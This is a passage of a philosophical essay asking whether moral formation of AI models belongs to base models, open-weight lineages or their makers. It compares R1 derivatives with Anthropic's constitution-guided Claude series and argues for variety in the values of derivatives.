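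The makers of R1's descendants come closer than the models themselves to carrying out moral formation as a family. Microsoft tested its own version of R1 against Perplexity's on the same prompts and published its criticisms, and Perplexity fixed its service after quantization brought back the old refusals. Both companies were in effect arguing about how R1 should have answered. Huawei and Zhejiang University had such different aims that they barely took part in that argument.

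Arguments across generations also depend on written records. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card. A fine-tuner who starts from one of those models may know nothing about what earlier trainers were trying to achieve, and so cannot agree or disagree with them.

MacIntyre believes that modern life lacks any coherent moral code, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*. He would probably make the deeper complaint that a model trained on modern text learns the language of many traditions without being brought up in any of them. Even someone less pessimistic than MacIntyre might accept this as a description of a base model, which can write a sermon and then a convincing attack on it.

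The makers and their communities are the better candidates for traditions, since their practices can continue even when a new model contains none of the old weights. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence of such continuity. In the study, 15 models from six "families", meaning series from different makers, answered a questionnaire about moral concerns while playing various personas. A model counted as robust if its answers varied little within a persona, and as susceptible if they varied a lot between personas.

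Robustness varied more than tenfold and depended almost entirely on the series. The Claude models were about 30 times as robust as those from DeepSeek, xAI's Grok and Llama. The most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least, with no clear pattern by series. The paper infers that post-training mainly determines robustness and pretraining mainly determines susceptibility. This is plausible but indirect, because companies also differ in their pretraining, and the 15 models include only two or three per series. A robust model's answers are steady but not necessarily good. Still, something in how each company trains its models seems to recur from one model to the next.

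The appeal to traditions works less well for someone who uploads one fine-tune under a pseudonym and never returns. That person may have learned a lot from other fine-tuners or may just have copied a script.

### The view that nothing is being formed

Looking for a unit of moral formation may be a mistake. Keshet accepts that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral standards but denies that the model can properly be held responsible for them. A bank statement can be misleading without the paper it is printed on having a bad character. On this view, improving a model's answers is product design, and comparing it to upbringing only causes confusion.

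*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) provides some empirical support. Morally irrelevant distractions changed the models' judgements in similar ways. Negative ones in particular led them to choose less moral actions and to disapprove more of other people's behaviour. The paper relates this to situationism, the view in moral psychology that seemingly minor features of a situation can strongly affect moral judgement. A situationist would advise a recovering alcoholic to stay out of bars instead of relying on willpower. The paper similarly suggests shifting responsibility from models to the people who design, train, deploy and use them.

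The situationist objection is a good reason to doubt that a base model's character will guide its descendants in every situation. But situationists draw their evidence from people, and parents still bring up children whose moral judgements will depend partly on their surroundings. The objection therefore distinguishes models from pupils less sharply than Keshet's does.

Someone who rejects the metaphor and regards R1 as a product still has to decide whether to change the base model, a derivative or developers' habits. They can read "values" below as "patterns of behaviour" and use the same requirements.

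### Four requirements for a family's formation

Moral formation could belong to a family as a whole only if its members inherited values from a common source, someone had the authority to educate them all, corrections reached every member, and someone answered for failures. The table applies these requirements to one derivative, an open lineage and a closed series, in which one maker keeps the weights of successive models private.

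| Requirement | One derivative | An open lineage | A closed series such as Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values are inherited | Partly, from its base | Partly, until someone trains them away | Through data, methods and written principles, if not through weights |
| Someone has authority to educate | Whoever modifies it | Nobody, for the lineage as a whole | The maker |
| Corrections reach all members | They reach the developer's own copy | Only where each holder adopts them | They reach the models the maker still runs |
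| Someone answers for failures | Its developer, if anyone can find them | Several parties, each for a part | Chiefly the maker |

An open lineage does worst on corrections. Suppose that the developer of a base publishes a repaired version, and that the developer of each derivative rebuilds it on a repaired parent with probability $r$, independently of the others. The repair reaches a model $g$ generations below the base only if everyone along the line rebuilds:

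$$P(\text{repair arrives}) = r^g$$

If half of them do so, the repair reaches half of the children but only one in sixteen of the great-great-grandchildren. In real families, a repair can reach even fewer models. If nobody rebuilt the two fine-tunes behind most of the Granite 3.1 family, it would reach none of their descendants. $r$ is probably well below a half, because so many uploads have almost no users.

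Accountability for an open-weight lineage is also spread across more parties than for a closed series. List argues that people are responsible for what an AI system does only if they have played certain roles, such as designing it, authorizing its use or knowingly operating it. With a closed model, one company often fills most of these roles. With a service built on R1-1776, DeepSeek and Perplexity share the role of designer, and a third company may authorize and operate the service.

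The combined responsibility of all these people may be less than the harm seems to warrant. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held nobody adequately responsible. List and Pettit would hold the company itself responsible, as an agent in its own right. A lineage can't be held responsible in this way because it has no board to question or assets to seize.

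Claude comes much closer to meeting the requirements. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have, and uses it to train successive models. The continuity between models may come from the document and the people who interpret it rather than from any weights. In that respect, the series is more like a school that teaches each new class the same code of conduct than like a family.

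Anthropic can also revise its constitution, as it did in January 2026, when it replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer text that explains its reasons. It can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, and customers know whom to blame. The constitution covers Anthropic's main general-access models but not every specialized one, so even this series is not completely uniform. Publishing a constitution doesn't prove that the models follow it.

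By these requirements, moral formation belongs to the makers, including the people who make derivatives. An open lineage partly meets the inheritance requirement and fails the others. It matters in practice because one maker's successes and mistakes become another's starting point.

### The case for different descendants

Meeting all four requirements does not make someone a good educator. If Anthropic adopted a bad principle, the same arrangements that now spread its corrections would spread the error. People outside the company could complain or use another model, but they could not make their own version of Claude from its weights.

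Communities may also have good reasons to want descendants with different values. A Catholic hospice and a secular one might both want a model that comforts dying patients, yet disagree about what it should say when someone asks what happens after death. Both could be right about how to care for their own patients. MacIntyre held that all morality is to some degree local and particular. If he is right, no single set of values will suit every descendant. Someone who believes in universal moral truths could still accept different models for different settings, since the same principle can require different conduct in a hospice and a courtroom.

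A more practical argument is that models with the same values would tend to make the same mistakes. If every model used by hospitals came from one base model and kept its values, they could all share a blind spot about chronic pain, and no hospital could discover it by comparing its model with another's.

Open weights permit more variety than developers have so far produced. Fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their base models, and Zhang and colleagues found that models' values vary much less than people's. A small community may have every right to make its own derivative but lack the data, money or skills to do so.

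DeepSeek-R1-Safe is a hard case for defenders of this kind of variety. Its developers could say it reflects Chinese law and the "core values" of the society it serves, but Chinese citizens who want to discuss Tiananmen Square belong to that society too, and Huawei's account gives no sign that anyone consulted them. A developer has a better claim to speak for a community if its members can see what the developer changed, object to it and choose another model. Perplexity doesn't easily meet this standard either, because it never disclosed where it got R1-1776's new answers, though its users can at least go back to R1.

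One can accept variety among derivatives and still reject some of them. No community has a reasonable claim to a model that helps kill large numbers of outsiders, so the developer of a base model can try to make that limit last in its derivatives without imposing one community's tastes on others. It is harder to decide whether honesty should last in the same way, because nearly every community values it, but novelists and game designers need models that can lie in character.

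Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining is the most durable method so far, and it happens to suit the limits that communities are least likely to dispute. Values are easier to change later, which helps a community that has good reason to want different ones.
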